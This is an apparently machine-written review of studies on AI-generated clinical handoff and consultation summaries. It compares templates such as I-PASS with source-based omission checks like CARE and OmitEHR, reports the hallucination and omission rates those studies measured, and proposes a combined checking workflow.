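*Generative Artificial Intelligence Summaries to Facilitate Emergency Department Handoff* (2025) describes a test of GPT-4 summaries in the I-PASS format for patients moving from an emergency department to a ward. Emergency staff rated 50 of them during their shifts, giving a median of 4 out of 5 for both quality and usefulness. They had safety concerns about three (6%). With so few summaries, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

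Six responses were about missing medications, laboratory results or other essential details. I-PASS has no heading for medications or results, so a model can fill in the patient summary without them. Eight responses were about disagreements with the model's description of the patient's stability, vital signs or tests. Stability belongs under illness severity, the first I-PASS heading. The record may not contain a judgement of stability, so a model filling in this heading may have to make one itself.

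The 6% covers only cases that raised safety concerns, and the study had no summaries without I-PASS for comparison, so the results don't show that I-PASS cut omissions from 47% to 6%. The raters worked in the department that was sending the patients, so they were well placed to notice missing facts about patients they knew, but could not say what the ward staff would have needed.

An older system built by Hartman, Zhang and colleagues shows how much the choice of measure matters. As they describe in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), it used a template that a New York hospital already required for the same kind of transfer. A rule-based program copied in test results, vital signs and medications. Llama-2, a small model the researchers trained on the hospital's records, wrote the history, the possible diagnoses and the plan.

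The AI notes scored much higher than the physicians' notes on automated measures such as ROUGE-2 (0.322 against 0.088), which measures how many pairs of neighbouring words a text shares with a reference text. But the reference texts were handoff notes that the team had spent 200 hours improving, and the model was trained on other notes improved in the same way, which gave it an advantage over the physicians on these measures.

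Three emergency physicians then rated both notes for 50 patients, on scales where 5 is best.

| Rating | AI note | Physician's note |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Usefulness | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Safety | 4.06 | 4.50 |

The averages are close, but the worst cases differ more. In 13 of the 150 ratings, a physician put the risk from incomplete content in the AI note at the second-worst of five levels. No physician-written note received a rating that low for incomplete content. Both kinds of note followed the same template, so the template cannot explain the difference.

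Llama-2 is far behind current models, and later results are better. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) found that discharge notes were more complete and correct when doctors wrote them with a model's help. The median writing time fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds.

### Changing the template and keeping the model

None of these studies gave one model the same records with and without a template, which would be necessary to isolate the template's effect. Asgari and colleagues came closest by varying the instructions given to the same GPT-4 model, but all the instructions they compared in detail included headings or named fields, so their results show how one kind of template compares with another.

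| Change in the instructions | Major omissions in 25 notes | Minor omissions | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| New headings with descriptions of their content, and more detailed writing rules | 24 → 10 | 114 → 74 | 4 → 1 (major only) |
| Writing rules and a stricter limit on headings, added to a form with named fields | 61 → 0 | 130 → 54 | 4 → 3 (all) |
| A list of facts extracted from the transcript before writing | 24 → 47 | 114 → 188 | 4 → 25 (major only) |

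Named fields alone were not enough to prevent major omissions. The form in the second row already had them when the notes contained 61 major omissions, more than two per note. The researchers then added instructions for the model to be highly detailed, give the dose and frequency of each medicine, and record important negative findings, such as the absence of a fever. These additions made the template more like CONSORT and less like a handoff format with broad headings.

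The fall from 61 to zero is impressive, but it probably overstates how well the final version works. The researchers changed several things at once and used each result to plan the next experiment, apparently with the same 25 consultations throughout, so the final instructions may do less well on new consultations. A later method built around templates produced more major hallucinations and more minor omissions than the best instructions in the first row.

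*One note in three* (2026) covers three commercial AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded consultations. One of them wrote two notes for every consultation, each to a different template. This is a good way to compare the two templates, but it cannot show how either compares with free text. According to Fox and colleagues' summary of the results, 31.3% of 565 notes across the three products had at least one confirmed failure. The largest group of failures involved missing or wrong allergies and medications, even though clinical templates very often have a place for both.

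*FactsR* (2025), which describes another system for writing consultation notes, attributes some of its results to the template, which determines what information the note emphasises or ignores. The developers chose a general-purpose template rather than one designed for their test consultations. This makes the test more realistic, but they did not measure how much the choice affected the results.

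Some evidence suggests that structure helps when one AI agent takes over an unfinished task from another. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026), a structured record of the task's state increased the share of tasks on which the receiving model met every requirement by 7 to 12 percentage points for each of six models. Even with this record, GPT-5.4 met every requirement on only 52.1% of tasks, although its average score was 92.76. Kimi fully completed 67 more tasks with the record, but its average score fell by 3.33 points, so it must have done worse on the tasks it did not fully complete. These gains are in the receiving model's performance and do not show whether the record itself omitted less.

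### How headings can help and harm

A heading can reduce omissions by directing the model to a particular kind of content. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-4 no headings, and one of its summaries left out all the patient's scan results. A heading for scans would probably have prevented this. It is less clear that a heading for the physical examination would have prevented the omission of the heart murmur, because any other finding would have been enough to fill it. In the experiments by Asgari and colleagues, omissions fell when the instructions were more specific, which fits this explanation.

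The same heading can do harm if the source contains nothing to put under it. Fox and colleagues report that two of the three commercial scribes described a physical examination in their notes of telephone consultations. They presented what patients said as a doctor's findings. If a patient says on the telephone that her ankle is swollen, for example, the note may suggest that a doctor has examined the ankle, and the next doctor may see no need to examine it.

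Staff who tried a scribe in outpatient clinics described similar problems. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of survey respondents had seen hallucinations, including allergies, blood pressure, weight, living arrangements and smoking status that nobody had discussed. Clinical templates commonly ask for all of these, so empty headings are a likely cause, but the survey did not test this.

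Models also invent content even when they have no headings to fill. Williams and colleagues told GPT-4 not to add anything absent from the doctor's note, yet 42 of its 100 summaries contained hallucinations. It invented appointments with specialists 11 times and advice on when to return to the emergency department 7 times. GPT-4 had presumably learned that discharge summaries usually end with such details, so the type of document may have acted as an unwritten template.

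The notes also contained blanks where the hospital had removed text to protect patients' privacy. GPT-4 filled 15 of these with guesses. In the most dangerous case, the summary gave the diagnosis as vertigo, probably caused by a stroke, when the patient had a migraine. Removing headings from a template would not prevent this kind of mistake, because the gaps were in the notes themselves.

A safer approach is to let the model mark a heading as unanswered. Asgari and colleagues told GPT-4 to write "NOT MENTIONED" if the transcript had no information for a field. All four versions of the form with named fields included this instruction. The first version produced four hallucinations in 25 notes, and the last produced three. The researchers did not test the form without the instruction, so its effect is unknown.

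Their best instructions for free-form notes also told the model to leave out any section it had no information for. This makes notes shorter but brings back a problem seen in trial reports, where readers can't tell what a missing item means. A night doctor who reads "Allergies: not mentioned" at least knows to ask, but may not think to if the handoff has no allergies section. "No allergies" would be false reassurance if the subject never came up, and a rule that the note must always state whether the patient has drug allergies could encourage the model to write it anyway.

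### Handovers scored against the true state of the task

Most of these studies relied on clinicians to decide what a summary should have included. Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human–AI Task Handover* by using a computer game in which they knew the true state of every task. Thirteen students spent ten minutes fetching items and delivering messages for five patients on a simulated hospital floor. Nobody could finish in time, so each student wrote a report for a successor. The game logged each student's movements and deliveries, but not what the characters said.

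A useful report told the successor where each patient was, what the patient needed and where to get it. The researchers valued each fact by how much searching it would save, and gave partial credit for vague locations:

credit = 1 − (rooms still to search / rooms to search without the report).

A report that narrowed a search from five rooms to two earned 1 − 2/5, or 60%, of the points for that fact. If a patient no longer needed something, a report that didn't mention it got full credit, and a checker should treat items that don't apply in much the same way. False statements carried a separate penalty because they could send the successor to the wrong room.

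The researchers tested two ways of combining the student's report with the log. In the first, they gave both to a model and asked for a handover. In the second, a program turned both into lists of facts, flagged contradictions and removed facts that later events had made obsolete, and the model wrote the handover from the result. The combined cost in this table is the searching that a report did not save plus three times the cost of its false statements.

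| Report | Median combined cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Student's own report | 1,151 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, both sources given directly | 773 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, both sources reconciled first | 370 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, log only | 275 |
| GPT-5.6-terra, both sources reconciled first | 233 |
| GPT-5.6-terra, both sources given directly | 203 |

All the AI reports followed a rigid bulleted template, so the study cannot show whether a template reduces omissions, but it does show that a template does not keep out false content. With GPT-4.1-mini, giving the model the sources directly saved about as much searching as having the program reconcile them first, but the median penalty for false statements was 180 rather than 46. The newer GPT-5.6-terra did slightly better without the program, so this step may matter mainly for small, cheap models.

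The log-only reports do better on the combined measure than the reconciled reports from the same model, even though the reconciled reports saved more searching. Students sometimes misremembered names and places, and the program could not correct their mistakes about things the log did not record. Bishop and colleagues chose the factor of three themselves and do not base their conclusions on the combined measure. With a smaller penalty for false statements, the students' information could be worth including.

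The researchers also asked for exhaustive reports. These included 68% of the available facts, compared with 52% for shorter reports that focused on unfinished tasks, but both kinds saved a successor about the same amount of searching. Counting missing facts would have made the shorter reports look worse, even though a successor would have lost little that the researchers measured.

On average, 35% of the clauses in the students' reports contained strategy, warnings or other lessons from experience, such as advice to concentrate on one patient at a time. The template for the AI reports had no section for this, and the scoring gave no credit for it. Bishop and colleagues suggest keeping such advice word for word in a separate section, labelled as unverified by the system. Nobody took over the game from these reports, so it is unknown whether the advice would have helped a successor.

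## How can a check find important content that no item asks for?

To find important content that no item asks for, a checker has to start from the source, such as the patient's notes or a consultation transcript, and look for what the document leaves out.

The simplest method is to give a model both texts and ask whether anything important is missing, but this works badly. Fox and colleagues made pairs of consultation notes that were identical except that one lacked a known fact. The eight checker designs they tried scored the incomplete note lower in only 50% to 63% of pairs; guessing would achieve 50%. Rewording the question, taking votes over several answers and having software optimise the instructions did not produce a usable check.

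The models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each fact, one at a time. One version flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of those without. A cheaper version that did everything in a single request flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Both versions missed most of the incomplete notes, but they worked better than the open question because the list of facts gave the model specific things to look for, much as a template does.

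### Two scores for every sentence

Nobody wants a handoff that repeats the whole record, so the check has to judge both the salience and the coverage of each source sentence. If s(u) is the salience of a sentence u and c(u) is how fully the document covers it, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the rule is:

flag u if s(u) ≥ τ and 1 − c(u) ≥ γ

The threshold τ (tau) sets how salient a sentence must be, and γ (gamma) sets how poorly the document must cover it.

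In the invented night handoff, Mrs Lindqvist will accept a head scan if somebody phones her daughter, but no heading prompts the writer to include this. The table applies the rule to the SBAR version of that handoff, with invented scores and both thresholds at 0.5.

| Sentence in the patient's notes | Salience | 1 − coverage | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slipped in bathroom, hit her head." | 1.0 | 0.0 | No |
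| "Blood thinner stopped." | 1.0 | 0.0 | No |
| "Refused head scan at eleven." | 0.9 | 0.6 | Yes |
| "Will have the scan if somebody phones her daughter first." | 0.7 | 1.0 | Yes |
| "Would like a bed by the window." | 0.3 | 1.0 | No |
| "Ate half her lunch." | 0.2 | 1.0 | No |

The handoff records that the scan was not done but not that she refused it, so it only partly covers the refusal. It doesn't mention the daughter at all. A day doctor who saw these two flagged sentences side by side would very probably add both to the handoff.

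This depends on the nurse's sentence scoring 0.7, however. A model could easily misclassify it as family logistics and score it 0.3, and the search would then miss it. Lowering τ to 0.3 would catch it but would also flag the bed by the window, and in a real record with hundreds of sentences it could flag dozens of similarly trivial details.

Models do not judge importance consistently without written rules. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade how much the same facts mattered, they agreed with a kappa of only 0.177. With written grading rules the kappa was 0.662, although this comparison also used a different pair of models. Even a search without a template therefore seems to need a rule, written beforehand, for what counts as important.

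### How CARE sets the thresholds

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a way to choose τ and γ so that the search misses no more than a chosen share of omissions. It works as follows:

1. GPT-5 labels the source sentences of a set of documents for which human-written summaries exist. It marks each sentence as important or not, using the human summary as a guide, and as covered by the AI summary or not. An important sentence that the AI summary doesn't cover is a labelled omission.
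2. GPT-5-mini, a cheaper model that never sees the human summary, rates each sentence five times for importance and five times for coverage. The averages are the two scores.
3. CARE tries out pairs of thresholds on these documents and selects one pair.
4. For new documents only the cheaper model runs, and CARE highlights the sentences that pass both thresholds.

CARE measures its own failures as a loss for each document:

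loss = labelled omissions it did not flag / all labelled omissions

If a document has 20 labelled omissions and CARE misses three, the loss is 0.15. A document with no labelled omissions has a loss of zero. In the main tests, the researchers allowed an average loss of 0.15.

The two thresholds have to be set together. Suppose someone sets τ alone so that 17 of the 20 omissions pass, which exactly meets the target, and then adds a plausible γ. The extra condition can only remove sentences, so if five of the 17 omissions fail it, perhaps because the summary mentions them vaguely, the search misses eight of 20, or 40%. When Bedi and colleagues added an uncalibrated coverage threshold, the average loss on their five datasets was between 18.8% and 49.8%.

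Dropping γ would keep the loss under control, but the reader would have to look at every important sentence, including those the summary already covers. For doctor-patient conversations, this meant flagging 57.3% of the source instead of 29.3%.

CARE therefore tests 441 pairs of thresholds, since each threshold can take 21 values from 0 to 1. It sorts the pairs in advance from permissive to strict. Starting with the pair that flags everything, it tests whether the average loss over all documents of the same kind could plausibly exceed 15%. It stops at the first pair that fails and uses the passing pair that flags the fewest sentences. Fixing the order beforehand matters because picking the best-looking of 441 pairs would probably mean picking one that did well by luck.

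The method needs at least 19 labelled documents. Thresholds could miss nothing in n documents by luck, and under the test the chance of that is 0.85ⁿ, which first drops below 5% when n is 19. In practice more documents help, because CARE can then certify stricter thresholds and flag less.

### What the guarantee covers

The calibration guarantees, with 95% confidence, that CARE misses on average no more than 15% of the labelled omissions in a document. The researchers checked this on documents they had not used for calibration.

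| Source | Sentences per document | Share of sentences flagged | Average loss | Documents with at least one missed omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 8 | 26% | 2.0% | 3% |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 52 | 29% | 5.7% | 12% |
| Hospital discharge notes | 115 | 62% | 10.4% | 63% |
| Biomedical articles | 169 | 72% | 7.4% | 56% |
| All notes from a hospital stay | 359 | 66% | 9.1% | 94% |

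The average loss is well below 15% everywhere, but the average doesn't show how much was missed for any one patient. CARE missed something in 94% of the longest records. Many of the short ones contain only one or two labelled omissions, so a single miss is at least half the total. CARE missed at least half in about one conversation in 20. The guarantee also no longer holds if new documents differ from those used for calibration, so a hospital would have to calibrate CARE on its own records.

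For long records, CARE has readers look at 62% to 72% of the source, which saves them little reading. Most of what it flags isn't missing content that matters. In a sample of 16 discharge notes, GPT-5 labelled only 15% of the sentences as omissions, so if CARE flags 62%, at least three-quarters of its flags are unnecessary by its own standard.

The guarantee also applies only to omissions as GPT-5 labels them, and clinicians may disagree with GPT-5 about what a summary should include. Two clinicians independently labelled a sample of 15 conversations. CARE's loss on the sample was 3.3% by GPT-5's labels, 6.7% by one clinician's and 21.0% by the other's, which is over the limit. Fifteen conversations are too few for a precise figure, but the gap between the clinicians shows that a guarantee to find 85% of omissions depends on who decides what counts as an omission.

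Every labelled omission also counts equally. In the paper's worked example, a man with heart failure comes in after an emergency visit. The two labelled omissions in the summary are that he has no vision problems and that his cataract surgery and skin cancer removal went well. CARE flagged both, but missing either would probably have done him little harm. Bedi and colleagues note that the method could give serious omissions more weight, but they had no clinically validated weights.

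### Did the flags help readers?

In a small study, three clinicians compared AI summaries with the source, highlighted what was missing and edited the summaries. They did 38 reviews without CARE and 37 with it. Reviews uncovered 50.4% of the labelled omissions without CARE and 79.0% with it, and took just over 11 minutes each either way.

The 79.0% includes every omission that CARE flagged, even if the clinician did not act on it. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose only from 50.4% to 60.3%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08). They highlighted about half of the sentences that CARE had flagged. In the 70 edited summaries that GPT-5 relabelled, editing had reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points both with and without CARE. So there is no sign yet that the flags made the final summaries more complete.

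The study is too small to settle this. All three clinicians co-authored the paper, and they used an earlier version of CARE that flagged only 56.7% of the labelled omissions. But they found another 22.3% that CARE had not flagged, so the highlighting did not stop them from searching for themselves. This is mildly reassuring, given the suspicion that radiologists stop looking once they have completed a template.

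### Learning salience from past summaries

Hospitals have decades of summaries that clinicians wrote without AI, and these show what clinicians thought worth including. Lin and colleagues used them to build OmitEHR, which learns which content is important from clinicians' past choices instead of relying on a language model's judgment. For 5,000 hospital stays, they had GPT-5-mini mark which of the 2.9 million sentences in the notes appeared, directly or indirectly, in the clinician's account of the stay. They then trained a small model on 3,500 of these stays to predict which sentences a clinician would use.

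For a new summary, OmitEHR ranks all the sentences in the notes, keeps the K most salient and has a language model check whether the summary covers them:

flagged sentences = (the K most salient sentences) ∩ (sentences with no coverage)

The researchers set K at 100. This fixes the number of coverage checks regardless of the record's length, so checking a summary costs between $0.03 and $0.13. CARE has to score every sentence and costs about $0.87 on the longest records. However, any sentence ranked below 100th is dropped before the coverage check. A typical stay in the test set had about 600 sentences, of which 37% (about 220) were labeled salient. On average, the top 100 contained 52% of a stay's salient sentences.

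Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked flags for each of 25 AI summaries. At least one of them confirmed 141 of the 250 flags as meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 71. When GPT-5-mini scored salience instead, at least one clinician confirmed 83 flags and both confirmed 17. However, the two ways of scoring salience did not differ significantly on 300 sentences that clinicians had labelled.

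These figures measure precision, not how many omissions OmitEHR missed. To count those, the clinicians would have had to read every record in full. The 250 flags also included no deliberately wrong ones, so it is unknown how readily the clinicians would have confirmed a wrong flag.

When they rejected a flag, it was far more often because they thought the content unimportant than because they found it already in the summary. Salience thus seems harder to judge than coverage, though coverage is difficult too. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests whether a summary covers a fact by changing that fact in the source and measuring whether the unchanged summary becomes less probable to a language model, as it should if the summary mentions the fact. Given one summary with the fact and one without, this method picks the one with the fact 76% to 83% of the time. Correcting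 for the effect of rewording the source lowers that to about 60%, and somebody still has to decide which facts to test.

### Repeating the omissions of the past

Past summaries record what doctors wrote, which isn't always what they should have written. If doctors forget to mention a patient's blood thinner in one summary out of five, a model still learns from the other four that it usually belongs there and will flag its absence. The model can therefore correct mistakes that individual doctors make at random.

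A model trained on doctors' past summaries can't correct an omission that nearly all the doctors make, because the training data doesn't distinguish facts they habitually overlook from facts that don't matter. Suppose 100 past patients set a condition for accepting a test, as Mrs Lindqvist did, and only five of their summaries mention it. The model learns that such sentences have about a 5% chance of inclusion, ranks them below hundreds of others and never sends them to the coverage check.

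Clinicians' notes leave out a good deal. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations, and every note had at least one material discrepancy. In one collection, the average was 10.7 per note, and over half of all discrepancies, material or not, were missing facts. The standard was strict, but researchers often treat these notes as the correct answer when they score AI summaries.

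Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their labels have the same gaps as past summaries. CARE has a milder form of this problem because GPT-5 uses a human summary to judge what is important. The purpose of the summaries also matters. OmitEHR learned from accounts of completed hospital stays, which explain what happened, but a night doctor needs to know what might happen before morning. A version for handoffs would have to learn from past handoffs, and 65% of those that Arsoniadis and colleagues examined contained an error, usually an omission.

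### Important for what?

*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) defines importance by relevance to diagnosis, without relying on past summaries. GPT-4 lists the facts in a conversation and up to ten conditions the patient might have, then sorts the facts into evidence for and against each. An omitted fact gets a penalty of 1 if it is critical to the diagnosis, 0.5 if it is important and 0.1 otherwise.

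A fact can also get a high penalty if it is the only clue to an underlying process, such as inflammation. If n facts point to the same process, each scores 1/n, and the final penalty is the higher of the two scores. Pain and swelling at the same joint would score 1/2 each, because a doctor who hears about one can still suspect inflammation. A patient's fondness for iceberg lettuce normally gets 0.1. It gets 1 if it is the only evidence for an infection with Listeria, a bacterium that can contaminate food, even if the infection is unlikely.

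Three doctors agreed with GPT-4's importance ratings for 89.3% of the facts they checked, though the researchers showed them some of the model's answers in advance. They agreed on whether a fact was missing for 80.0%.

This weighting suits the history a doctor takes before making a diagnosis, but it would fail Mrs Lindqvist. Her wish to have her daughter phoned would get the minimum penalty of 0.1 because it isn't evidence for or against any disease, yet it determines whether she has the scan. In a handoff, the weight of a fact should therefore depend on what the next doctor would do differently if they knew it, which covers more than the diagnosis.

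### Criteria written for each case

Experts can also decide case by case what a good answer must contain, as the doctors in the Geneva study did for their simulated patients. HealthBench, which tests AI models on health conversations, is the largest collection of such case-specific criteria. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote its 48,562 criteria, each for a particular conversation. HealthBench too combines fixed items with case-specific ones, as it also includes 34 predefined criteria for critical behaviour such as referring someone to emergency care.

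*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) uses HealthBench to grade the AI answers in Google's search results. Questions had a median of 12 criteria. About 30% of the criteria described content to avoid, which a search for omissions would not cover. GPT-4.1 did the grading and agreed with physicians slightly more than they agreed with each other (F1 scores of 0.707 and 0.681), so models can apply such criteria about as consistently as physicians do.

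Criteria of this kind can also separate omissions from errors. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) found that models omitted 33.4% of the necessary decisions and got 0.3% wrong when planning a patient's initial tests. When determining how far the cancer had spread, they omitted 3.1% and got 48.2% wrong, so a check for omissions would be of little use there, though it would be valuable when planning tests.

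Writing the criteria takes experts a long time. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) had 20 clinicians write weighted criteria for 823 consultations. For each consultation, clinicians also chose the best and worst of several AI notes, and a set of criteria passed only if a model using it always scored the best note above the worst. Only 3,060 of 5,797 sets passed. According to *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), this work took a median of 18 minutes per case, and clinicians found some of their reasoning hard to turn into criteria.

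Different experts also write different criteria. In the later experiments, rankings of the same notes by two clinicians' criteria had an agreement of 0.38 to 0.43, where 1 is an identical ranking and 0 is no relationship. Rankings by model-written criteria, which cost about a thousandth as much, agreed with the clinicians' at 0.42 to 0.46. Agreement was low partly because most notes by then scored near the maximum, which left little difference to rank.

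Shah and colleagues required every set of criteria to include one on overall completeness, presumably to catch anything the others missed. To score it, a model must answer the same open question that models answered badly in the tests by Fox and colleagues, and it may reward a note for seeming complete.

Case-specific criteria are a good way to test an AI system before a hospital adopts it, since people can reuse them for each new version. They are of little use for checking tonight's handoff, because someone who thinks to write the criterion "mentions that the daughter needs a phone call" has already noticed the fact and could add it to the handoff in much less time.

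### Putting the checks together

For everyday use, a hospital could combine a template with a search of the source and a human reader:

1. Decide which items apply to this patient, and answer each one that does. If the notes contain nothing about allergies, the handoff states that they don't.
2. Have the model quote the source sentence behind each answer, and let an ordinary program confirm that the sentence exists.
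3. Search the source for salient sentences that the completed handoff doesn't cover. The model that scores salience should not see the template, or it may take the headings as its definition of what matters.
4. List the five or ten highest-ranked sentences in a separate section, word for word and with their place in the notes.
5. Ask the day doctor, who knows the patient, to add what belongs in the handoff and dismiss the rest. The doctor also adds anything important that never reached the notes.
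6. Record these additions. If the same kind of content keeps turning up, such as reasons for refusing a test, consider making it an item.

In Mrs Lindqvist's case, the template would ensure that the handoff covers her fall and what to do if she gets worse. The search would then show the day doctor the nurse's sentence, and the day doctor could phone the daughter before leaving or ask the night doctor to do it.

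Unlike the open fields in human templates, the separate section already contains suggestions, so the doctor does not have to remember what to write there. It has to be short because doctors in the nine-hospital I-PASS study spent about 2.5 minutes handing over each patient, which is too little time to read two-thirds of the record. A fixed limit like OmitEHR's keeps the section short but loses CARE's guarantee, since the limit could exclude an important eleventh sentence.

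### What the combination still misses

A template and a source search have different blind spots.

| | An item asks for it | No item asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| The source contains it | Both checks can find it | Only the source search can find it |
| The source does not contain it | The template check shows a gap | Neither check can find it |

If nobody asked Mrs Lindqvist about allergies, the notes won't mention them and a source search will have nothing to flag. A template with a heading for allergies will at least expose the gap. But if the nurse never wrote down the remark about the daughter, neither the search nor the template will reveal the omission. The remark can then come only from a person, whether the nurse, the patient, or a night doctor who asks why the scan wasn't done. CARE's formula could still give a loss of zero, because it counts only omissions of content that is in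 the source.

The notes may also leave out that something did not happen. If the day doctor ordered a blood test at noon and the laboratory lost the sample, the notes may not mention the missing result. An item on pending tests would help, because it makes somebody look for them.

Other facts are in the source but matter only in combination. "Takes a herbal remedy for low mood" and "started a new heart drug" may each seem unimportant, but some herbal remedies make some heart drugs less effective. A system that scores each sentence separately can miss the interaction. OmitEHR also uses the other sentences in the record, but this improved its ranking only slightly.

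Repetition can also hide an omission. In the notes that Fox and colleagues studied, about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. When the researchers removed a fact from its proper section but left a restatement elsewhere, neither of their improved methods flagged the omission. A night doctor who reads only the action list would not see the remaining mention.

None of these studies tested the full combination. The clinicians who used CARE had a source search but no template, and OmitEHR's reviewers judged flags without using them to correct a summary. A trial could start with patient cases that include known facts outside the template, some of which only a colleague remembers. Researchers would randomly assign doctors to prepare handoffs with the template, the source search, both or neither. They would count how many of those facts reached the next doctor and how many required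 items went missing, and measure how long each handoff took.
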